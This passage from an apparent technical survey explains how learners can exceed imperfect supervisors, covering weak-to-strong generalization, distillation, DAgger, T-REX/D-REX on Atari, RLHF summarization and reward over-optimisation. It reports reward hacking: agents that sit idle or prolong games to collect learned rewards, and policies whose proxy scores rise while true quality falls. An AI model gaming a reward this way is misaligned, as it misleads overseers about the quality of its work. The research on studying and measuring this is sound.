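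Incomplete copying is a more serious alternative explanation for the student's gain. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of zero. In reward modelling, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point added about 15 points of PGR on language tasks and 5 in reward modelling, but the researchers could find that point only by checking the correct labels. So the gain depends partly on how long training lasts.

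Incomplete copying and prior knowledge can work together. Suppose, for example, that the correct score for each of two questions is 1, and a weak model gives them 1 and 0.4. Pre-training has led the strong model to treat the two questions as the same kind, so fine-tuning can only give them equal scores. The closest fit to the weak labels is 0.7 for both.

- The weak model's squared error is 0² + 0.6² = 0.36.
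- The student's squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.
- The squared disagreement between them is also 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

The student improves by exactly as much as its predictions differ from the labels. It improves because its prior knowledge stops it from copying the mistake. If the weak model had scored both questions 0.4, the student would have copied both scores and would not have improved.

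*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for models that output probabilities. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement. The paper finds that the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective, so knowledge in the base model is only part of the explanation. The supervisor has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and too much training makes the student overfit to the supervisor's labels.

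The chess puzzle results fit this account less well. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, although they presumably had more ability to bring out. Burns and colleagues also could not explain why the results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language tasks.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" notes that its setup may make the method look better than it is. Human text probably contained versions of many of these tasks, so the large models had already seen good human answers during pre-training. A model with superhuman abilities would have no such examples to draw on. As a partial check, the paper reports a test in which AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled pictures for a newer vision model pre-trained without classification labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet. A future model that learned from human text may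 also be very good at predicting human mistakes, and might then copy its supervisors' errors far more faithfully than the models in these experiments did.

### Reasoning traces

The strongest case against the idea that imitation copies only style came in 2025 from student models trained on reasoning traces, the long written workings that some models produce before answering. That January, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the reasoning model R1 along with smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from R1, without reinforcement learning. It tested them on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition that marks only the final answer, so a confident tone does not raise the score. DeepSeek reported that the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 79.8% for R1.

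Another model, s1, needed far fewer examples. It is an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on 1,000 traces from a Google Gemini model. Fine-tuning raised its score on the same competition from about 27% to 50%, and making it continue past the point where it would have stopped raised the score to 57%. The Gemini model scored 60%.

These students learned to do more than sound like their teachers, but neither surpassed its teacher on this test. A thousand examples also seem too few to teach much new mathematics. More likely, the model learned from them to work through a problem at length using mathematics it had already learned. If so, the s1 result supports the same explanation as the 2023 experiments, but "style" understates what transferred, because a habit of writing out and checking intermediate steps changes which problems a model can solve.

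Compared with the attempt to copy ChatGPT, the base models were much stronger, the examples included the working as well as the answer, and the training covered a narrower range of tasks. The last difference fits what Gudibande and colleagues found with their 6,000 factual questions.

### How small errors accumulate

Errors can compound over a long trace, a problem roboticists had studied years earlier. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a mistake changes the input for every later token. A car trained on recordings of a careful driver has the same problem. The driver never drifts onto the verge, so no recording shows how to get back on the road. Once the car makes a small error, it is in a situation unlike any in its training data and is more likely to make another.

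Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classical bound for this. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of following policy π for T steps, where each step costs at most 1, and let π* be the expert. If the copy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can ruin. A copy that errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers spends an average of about 4.9 steps off course over 100 steps, and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many.

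Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first imitates the expert. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner trains on these labels together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In the driving example, the expert would now also label what to do when the car has drifted onto the verge.

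If ε is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, the extra loss is at most uTε, where u is the most loss a single mistake can add once the expert takes over. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

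*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low imitation error still doesn't guarantee success once a robot acts for itself. It also notes that robots trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not. The survey recommends checking the data and the conditions of use before blaming imitation for a failure.

### A less pessimistic bound

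The T² in the classical bound made imitation look hopeless for long tasks. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, start from a result that Foster and colleagues published in 2024, which revised this view for models trained with the usual logarithmic loss. Suppose the learner chooses among |Π| policies, one of which is the expert's, and sees n complete demonstrations. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

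J(π*) − J(π) ≤ C·R·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

Here J is reward rather than cost, R is the most reward a whole attempt can earn (1 for a mathematics problem marked right or wrong), and C is a constant. The number of steps, T, does not appear, and a rough argument shows why. If the copy errs with probability ε per step, an attempt contains an error with probability at most Tε, and the loss is then at most R, however early the error came. But n demonstrations of T steps contain nT examples, so ε can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/(nT), and T cancels out.

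This is consistent with the older bound, which takes ε as given and doesn't specify how much data is needed to reach it. The newer result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which may not be true for a small model copying a large one or a robot that sees less than its human teacher.

Foster and colleagues also showed that access to a perfect expert during training gives no advantage in the worst case. In practice, though, students that train on their own attempts often do better than students that copy finished traces, and Sriraman and colleagues investigated why.

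### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. One round goes as follows.

1. The student receives a prompt and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher reads that answer and, at each position, gives its probabilities for the next token after what the student has written so far.
3. The training program compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at each position.
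4. It adjusts the student to bring the two closer, and the next round uses fresh answers from the changed student.

For a prompt q and an answer o of |o| tokens, a common form of the loss is

L = E[(1/|o|)·Σₜ KL(π(· | q, o before t) ‖ π_teacher(· | q, o before t))], with o drawn from the student π.

Suppose the student has written "3 + 4 =" and gives "7" and "8" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at that position is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It reaches zero at 0.9 and 0.1, when the student gives the wrong answer as often as the teacher does.

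The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes, which finished traces may never show. It also gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer. But the student is still trained to match the teacher's behaviour. Its own samples determine the contexts in which the two are compared, and they don't by themselves train it to outperform the teacher.

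### Learning from a teacher that makes random mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy training by assuming an imperfect teacher. At each step, this teacher follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a source of noise. The student's goal is to match the good policy.

At a noise rate of 20% per step, only about one in 1,000 demonstrations of 31 steps is free of errors. Each error in a demonstration written by the teacher also spoils the steps after it. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with length. At this noise rate, going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies it by about five billion. If the student writes the attempts and the teacher only labels each step, one wrong label doesn't spoil the steps after it. The number of rounds needed then grows at most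 with the square of the length, so the same doubling multiplies that limit by four.

These results assume that the student is given the form of the noise. When the source of the noise is unknown, a similar guarantee provably holds if the good policy always picks one action and the noise is neither too frequent nor too concentrated on a particular wrong action. A vote among chess players avoids their blunders under the same condition.

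They tested the theory on a small student model that had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing out its intermediate results. At each position, the teacher had a 20% chance of writing a random token, and after one error every later token was random. Supervised fine-tuning taught the student nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation also failed. The version suggested by the theory, in which the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling, reached perfect accuracy.

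A second test used school mathematics problems, with a one-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google as teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as student. The teacher solved about 60% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. With the temperature-4 teacher, the student still learned to solve some problems when trained with one variant of the new method, but solved none when trained with fine-tuning or ordinary on-policy distillation.

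In both tests the student outperformed its teacher. But the researchers had added the noise themselves, and raising the temperature never changes which token is most likely. The teacher's probabilities still contained the right answers. The proofs likewise show only that the student will approach the good policy underneath the noise, and that policy would include any mistake the teacher makes consistently.

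With a stronger teacher and no added noise, on-policy distillation tends to level off. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with reinforcement learning (RL) on five sets of competition problems. The teacher was an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RL. The students were a smaller Qwen model and the smallest of DeepSeek's trace-trained models, with 1.5 billion parameters. Distillation improved the students quickly, but their scores soon flattened and sometimes fell, especially when teacher and student came from different families. RL improved them more slowly but for longer. Drawing eight answers per problem instead of one made little difference to distillation, so a shortage of samples probably didn't cause the plateau.

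Adding the two losses together didn't solve the problem, since scores still declined late in training. Wang and colleagues instead use the reward to determine which answers become more likely. Within a successful answer, tokens get more of the credit if the teacher gives them a higher probability than the student does. Unsuccessful answers get the ordinary RL penalty, with no weighting by the teacher. They report that this method outperforms both RL and on-policy distillation, including with a teacher from another model family. Because the teacher's probabilities only affect how credit is divided, training can still improve the student after it matches them.

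## Atari games: learning from poor play ranked from worst to best

Brown and colleagues studied a learner that had only poor demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, whereas a distilled student learns from a teacher that can usually do the task. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), used these ranked demonstrations to learn to play Atari video games. It scored higher than its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four of them.

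### From comparing clips to ranking whole games

T-REX builds on earlier work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for goals that people can recognise but not demonstrate. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A reward network learns to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, while the agent practises to get high scores from the network. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips, which nobody had demonstrated.

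In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", agents learned Atari games from 5,500 human comparisons between clips of play per game. They matched or beat agents trained on the real score in some games and fell short in others. The comparisons worked better than the real score in Enduro, a racing game in which an agent exploring at random seldom passes another car. People preferred clips that showed any progress towards passing, so the agent could start learning before it first passed a car.

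*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added expert demonstrations, which the agent imitated before improving through comparisons. According to Brown and colleagues, the agent beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, despite 3,400 comparisons per game. They attribute this partly to a term in the training objective that favours the demonstrator's actions over the alternatives.

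T-REX needs no comparisons during practice. It works as follows.

1. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on a game's real score and saved copies of it while it was still weak. The copies produced twelve recordings of full games.
2. They ranked the recordings by real score, which gives 66 pairs.
3. They trained a reward network on 6,000 pairs of clips cut from these recordings. The network receives four frames at a time, with the score and remaining lives hidden, and outputs a number.
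4. A new agent practised for 50 million frames, using the network's output as its reward.

A clip's score is the sum of the network's outputs over the clip. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss and treats the clip from the better recording as preferred. A good player can have a bad few seconds, so some clip labels are wrong. The clip from the better recording starts no earlier in the game than the other clip. Brown and colleagues think this helps because it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

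### What a ranking adds

The best recording alone provides little information about why it is good. It is optimal even under a reward of zero for everything, because every way of playing is then equally good. Two recordings of different rank are enough to rule out that reward.

Suppose a game gives a reward of *a* for each brick destroyed and *b* for each second survived, and a learner has to infer *a* and *b* from three ranked recordings.

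| Recording | Bricks | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 4 | 40 |
| Middle | 10 | 90 |
| Best | 20 | 70 |

The best recording ranks above the middle one, so 20a + 70b > 10a + 90b, or a > 2b. The middle one ranks above the worst, so 6a + 50b > 0, or b > −0.12a. Together, these inequalities mean that a is positive and b lies between −0.12a and 0.5a. The rankings therefore imply that bricks are good and that one brick is worth more than two seconds of survival.

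A game with 200 bricks and 300 seconds would be far better than any recording. With a = 1, its reward exceeds the best recording's by 180 + 230b, which is at least 152 for every allowed b. Every reward that fits the ranking therefore scores this game above all the recordings, and RL can search for games like it.

The same ranking also allows a reward that favors doing nothing over playing well. If b = 0.1, a player who does nothing for 5,000 seconds earns 500, while the 200-brick game earns only 230. If the middle recording had lasted 60 seconds instead of 90, the ranking would even have fitted a reward for survival alone, because better games would always have been longer.

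*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) generalises this argument. Each comparison rules out some possible rewards. Under simplifying assumptions, a random comparison removes half of the wrong rewards that remain, so seven remove over 99%. The 66 pairs in T-REX are less informative than 66 random ones because 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also treats comparisons as constraints that shrink the set of rewards compatible with imperfect demonstrations.

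### Scores against the recordings

The imitation baseline in the table is a form of behaviour cloning that, like T-REX, sees the screen but not the player's actions.

| Game | Average recording | Best recording | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
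| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX's scores are averages over 30 plays, but they come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse. The imitation baseline scored below the average demonstration in all eight games. Having to guess the actions probably hurt it. In later experiments, Brown and colleagues included the actions when they trained a cloned policy, and it roughly matched the average demonstration in most games. In Q*bert it beat the best demonstration, with 1,014 points against 850.

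The recordings set a low standard. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* covers seven of these games with far better demonstrations. T-REX beats the best of those only in Breakout, where the best expert demonstration scored 79. The best expert demonstration in Seaquest scored 101,120.

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best recording in the strongest set travelled a distance of 7.95. T-REX reached 15.8, almost the same as an agent trained on the true reward. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, the weakest set showed it crawling. T-REX learned a similar crawl but travelled nearly four times as far. For Ant, a four-legged robot, T-REX did much worse than the best recording when it learned from the stronger recordings.

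### Q*bert, Pong and Hero

Brown and colleagues tested the reward network directly, since a high score does not prove that it extrapolated well. They gave it recordings much better than those it had trained on and compared its predictions with the real scores. The two matched well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with no aliens left, though no training recording had got that far.

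In Q*bert the predictions matched poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best recording by repeatedly luring Coily, an enemy snake, off the edge of the board. No recording showed this trick, so the agent must have found it by exploring. The learned reward was good enough to reinforce the trick, but that doesn't mean the network could recognise good play in general.

In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner. All the recordings came from losing players, and narrow losses usually take longer, so the ranking may not have separated game length from skill. T-REX lost by two points on average, compared with six in the best recording, but it did not learn to win. In Hero, which combines a maze with several objectives, the learned reward's predictions were also poor and the agent scored nothing.

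### Rankings and recordings from people

The rankings so far came from the real scores. To test human rankings, Brown and colleagues showed pairs of the same recordings to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They collected six judgements per pair and used the most common answer. They report that these labels agreed with the true ranking for 63% to 88% of pairs, but their detailed results give 59% for Enduro.

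T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. In Beam Rider, where only 63% of the labels were right, it scored 3,457, slightly more than with the true ranking. In Enduro its score fell from 587 to almost zero. Label accuracy alone does not explain these results, because 80% of the labels in Pong were right and T-REX's score still dropped from −2 to −13.

They also replaced the recordings with games by human novices, ranked by their actual scores. T-REX beat the best human recording in three of five games, scoring 6,869 against 875 in Q*bert, 1,092 against 470 in Space Invaders and 20,000 against 4,210 in Video Pinball. It failed to do so in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which, like Hero, involve mazes and several objectives.

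Recordings can be ranked without a judge. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues ranked the recordings by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later ones were better. On most sets of recordings, the results were similar to those with the true ranking.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues introduced later in 2019, starts with unranked demonstrations. For each Atari game, it trained a cloned policy on ten demonstrations, then made the clone play worse by replacing each action with a random one with probability ε. The clone played 20 games at each of five values of ε, from 2% to 100%, and D-REX ranked games higher when ε was lower. The remaining steps are the same as in T-REX.

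The extra information is the assumption that the demonstrator plays better than chance, so anything that becomes more common as noise increases is probably worse than what it replaces. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks (seven Atari games and two simulated robots). The exception was Pong, where the best demonstration won by 14 points and D-REX lost by 9.5 on average.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that more noise may not always mean worse play in more complex tasks. Even in Atari games, a clone without noise often got stuck, for example by never releasing a new ball in Breakout, so a little noise helped it. Brown and colleagues therefore started at 2% noise. They also added recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them last, because some agents had learned to sit at the start screen collecting small rewards.

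They prove a condition under which the trained agent must beat the average demonstration. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the game, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The condition is

J* − J(D) > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

J* is the expected total reward of the best possible policy, and J(D) is the demonstrations' average total reward. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learned reward is off by at most e in any state. d is the largest difference between the trained agent and the best possible policy in the expected discounted total of any feature.

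The right-hand side limits how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible play. If the demonstrations fall short by more than this, the agent must outperform them on average, so poor demonstrators are easier to beat. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.05, the last term is 10. If the best play earns 60 and the demonstrations average 30, the agent is sure to beat them as long as d is below 20. If they average 55, the gap is only 5 and the guarantee fails.

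The condition is hard to check in practice because e covers every state, including states absent from the demonstrations. It is also sufficient but not necessary, so an agent can exceed its demonstrations even if its reward is badly wrong.

### How much came from practice

An agent that practises for 50 million frames might improve with almost any sensible reward. Brown and colleagues tested this by training agents as D-REX does, but with a constant reward of +1 per time step, which contains no information from the demonstrations.

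| Game | Best demonstration | +1 per step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,123 |

Agents trained with only the constant reward beat the best demonstration in three games. Their gain over that demonstration was about three-quarters of D-REX's in Q*bert, two-thirds in Beam Rider and just over a quarter in Breakout. In these games an agent has to play reasonably well to stay alive, so learning to survive also raises its score. D-REX's huge score in Q*bert is therefore weak evidence that the ranking taught its agent much.

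In Enduro and Seaquest, an agent can make a game last by doing nothing, and agents trained on a constant reward scored almost no points. The learned reward was essential in those two games. In Space Invaders, agents fell short of the best demonstration with the constant reward but beat it with the learned one. T-REX probably also benefits from rewarding survival, since both methods convert the network's output to a positive number before the agent receives it.

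### Whether a learned reward holds beyond its data

Many rewards can fit the same ranking but disagree about better play. Brown, Coleman and colleagues measured this disagreement in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), using the twelve recordings from T-REX. They sampled 200,000 possible rewards, favouring those that fitted the ranking well, and used them to evaluate several agents.

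In Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing had an average predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four agents that played. The idle agent's real score was zero, but it survived for almost 100,000 steps and collected a small predicted reward at each one. Its predicted return varied widely across the sampled rewards, with a 5th percentile of −1,557. Such a low value can warn that an agent is exploiting the learned reward.

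The warning can also be false. An agent trained on the most probable reward in Breakout scored about 400, but its predicted return at the 5th percentile was −370. The best recording had scored only 32, so the ranking was also consistent with only the lower bricks counting. The agent did well because the network happened to generalise correctly. Brown and colleagues then added a recording of this agent to the top of the ranking and one of an idle agent to the bottom. The good agent's predicted return at the 5th percentile rose to 289, and the idle agent's average predicted return fell from 41 to −5.

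Christiano and colleagues found a similar problem when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. As an agent changes, it reaches situations that the early clips don't cover, so they concluded that people should keep comparing clips throughout training. *Imitating the Imperfect* makes the same criticism of the fixed rewards in T-REX and D-REX. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learned accurate rewards from flawed demonstrations whenever they identified the goal, but it had trouble with some complex rewards. It suggests collecting more reward labels in the states an agent reaches during RL.

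*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) argues that T-REX and D-REX assume near-optimal behaviour is already in the data and only uncover it. That claim does not fit the Atari results well, since the best Breakout recording scored 32 and no Space Invaders recording cleared the aliens. The paper studies a demonstrator who is competent but physically unable to perform the best behaviour. Its method learns a measure of progress from the states the demonstrator reaches, then lets the robot find a more efficient route.

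Learned rewards for images and text can also fail on new data. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) trained a model to predict absolute quality scores for older, lower-quality images. The model then gave most newer images the top score, so its scores could not show which were better. Training an image generator on such a reward would give it little signal for improvement.

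Comparisons avoid a fixed top score, but the network can still learn the wrong rule from them. In one experiment, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model to pick the odd one out of five foods, where the other four came from the same category in every training example. If that category is fruit, the rule "choose whatever is not a fruit" is always right in training but useless for finding the one vegetable among four desserts. On new categories, the model often did no better than chance. When it was also trained on unlabelled examples from the new categories, it learned the right rule.

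## Reddit summaries: human comparisons with and without fresh samples

A learned reward is harder to check on text than on Atari games, because a summary has no score apart from readers' opinions of it. Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). These summaries are ready-made demonstrations, and researchers have used them to try supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference learning and reinforcement learning (RL) on the same task.

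### Three methods on one dataset

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on these summaries, then improved the models in repeated rounds.

1. For each post, they took two summaries from a pool that included the current model, earlier models and the poster. A hired labeller chose the better one.
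2. They trained a reward model on these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.
3. They trained the fine-tuned model with RL to score well with the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from where it started.

The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons in several batches. To evaluate a model, they asked labellers to choose between its summary and the poster's own (the reference).

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RL model to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time, so imitation produced summaries slightly worse than the examples. For an RL model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%. The RL models wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered the preference for them by about five percentage points. Length explained about a third of the gap between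 the RL and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger RL model got a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the supervised model of the same size. It improved most on coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary included.

All of these models wrote at temperature 0, which works like a vote. The weakest chess model outplayed its sources at this setting, but the supervised summary models did not surpass theirs. This is probably because many posters leave out the same sort of thing, so the most typical summary leaves it out too. Another reason, according to Stiennon and colleagues, is that the SFT loss treats a made-up fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error.

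The RL models may not have learned to write anything the supervised model couldn't, because selecting among the supervised model's own summaries could account for the whole gain. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the supervised model writes n summaries and the reward model picks one. When best-of-n and RL reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries about equally good.

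### What beating a Reddit poster shows

The references are a low standard in one respect, because they were written for a different reader. Stiennon and colleagues told labellers to judge how well a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read it, but posters write quickly, for people who have the whole post in front of them. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about his first ever date, a trip to the beach. His own summary calls it a first date after three years in a relationship and says he is terrified. The RL model's summary is better for someone who can't read the post, since it says that this is his first ever date, that it is tomorrow and that they are cycling there.

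A second dataset shows that beating the reference summaries can mean little. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, labellers gave the published, human-written highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Adjusting for length reduced the copied sentences' score to 5.68, still slightly ahead. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 the highlights left out a key point, often because readers would already have seen it in the headline, and in 10 they contained information missing from the article. The Reddit references are harder to beat, since simple copying did poorly there.

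The RL models exceeded the typical demonstration, as judged by trained labellers. Nobody compared them with the best posters or with professional editors writing for the same purpose. The experiment also doesn't show that models learn more from comparisons than from demonstrations that take the same effort to produce. The labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, with detailed instructions and regular feedback. A fair test would have had them spend those hours writing good summaries for SFT, but Stiennon and colleagues say this was too expensive. Li and Liu object to this kind of unequal comparison. Some of the advantage credited to RL may come from the labellers' care.

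*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same method to GPT-3, using many kinds of written instructions that customers had submitted to OpenAI's service. Labellers found the answers from the resulting InstructGPT models more appropriate than GPT-3's, and the models followed explicit constraints in the instructions more reliably. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so this comparison doesn't by itself show that InstructGPT outperformed the people who wrote its demonstrations.

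### When a higher score means a worse summary

Reward over-optimisation happens when the measured score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it using human judges. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers liked them less even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

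Tracing such a curve in detail takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models on most of these choices, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. They took the tasks and the starting recipe from InstructGPT.

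They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The average gold reward, counted from the starting policy, followed

R(d) = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d) for RL.

α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how soon it turns down. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for RL. These values are invented for illustration. A reward of 1 means one standard deviation of the gold score.

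| KL divergence | Samples in best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 4 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| 20 | – | – | 1.08 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.47 |
| 148 | – | – | 0 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from 60,000 samples gives a worse answer than choosing from eight, though its proxy score is higher. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 4.5, and by a KL divergence of 148 the policy is no better than when it started. An engineer who could see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at the peak.

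Gao and colleagues found the same differences between the methods. RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and it peaked at a higher gold reward. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

They connect α and β to two kinds of error. The first is noise. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the answers with the highest scores owe part of their lead to luck. The real part of any gain is then

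Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

which is half if the two variances are equal. Noise of this kind makes the proxy promise too much but never turns the curve downward. The downturn, they suggest, comes mostly from outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had a bias of this sort. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time and the reward model only about 65%.

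Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could optimise against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation because they started out better, but they peaked at almost the same divergence as smaller ones. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as stopping it early would, but did not improve the quality available at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

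The gold model stands in for people, so these curves leave out another source of error, the difference between what a labeller chooses and what the labeller wants. Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human judges, which is good reason to think the pattern isn't limited to the artificial setting.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain grows roughly like

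√min(log M, K).

Their derivation treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is on average about σ·√(2·log N) above the mean when N is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so a policy can't do better than the best of those 2M. A divergence limit of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. The lower of these two limits determines the gain. The practical advice is to let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because faster growth risks over-optimisation and slower growth wastes some of the data.

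They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward over best-of-n runs with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak when the labels had no noise. Plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence is therefore stronger for very slow growth than for the square root. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

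Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of sampled answers. They did not train a policy by RL or have people judge the results, and they list both as future work. According to their review of the field, averaging several reward models or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically can reduce over-optimisation, but the standard precaution is still to limit how far the policy moves. As of September 2026, developers manage over-optimisation but have no general cure for it.

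### Training on pairs without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It starts from the formula used for the customer-service replies, in which the best policy multiplies each base probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With Z(x) for the rescaling factor, one can solve that formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β·log Z(x).

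The last term is the same for every reply to x, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two replies, and the loss becomes

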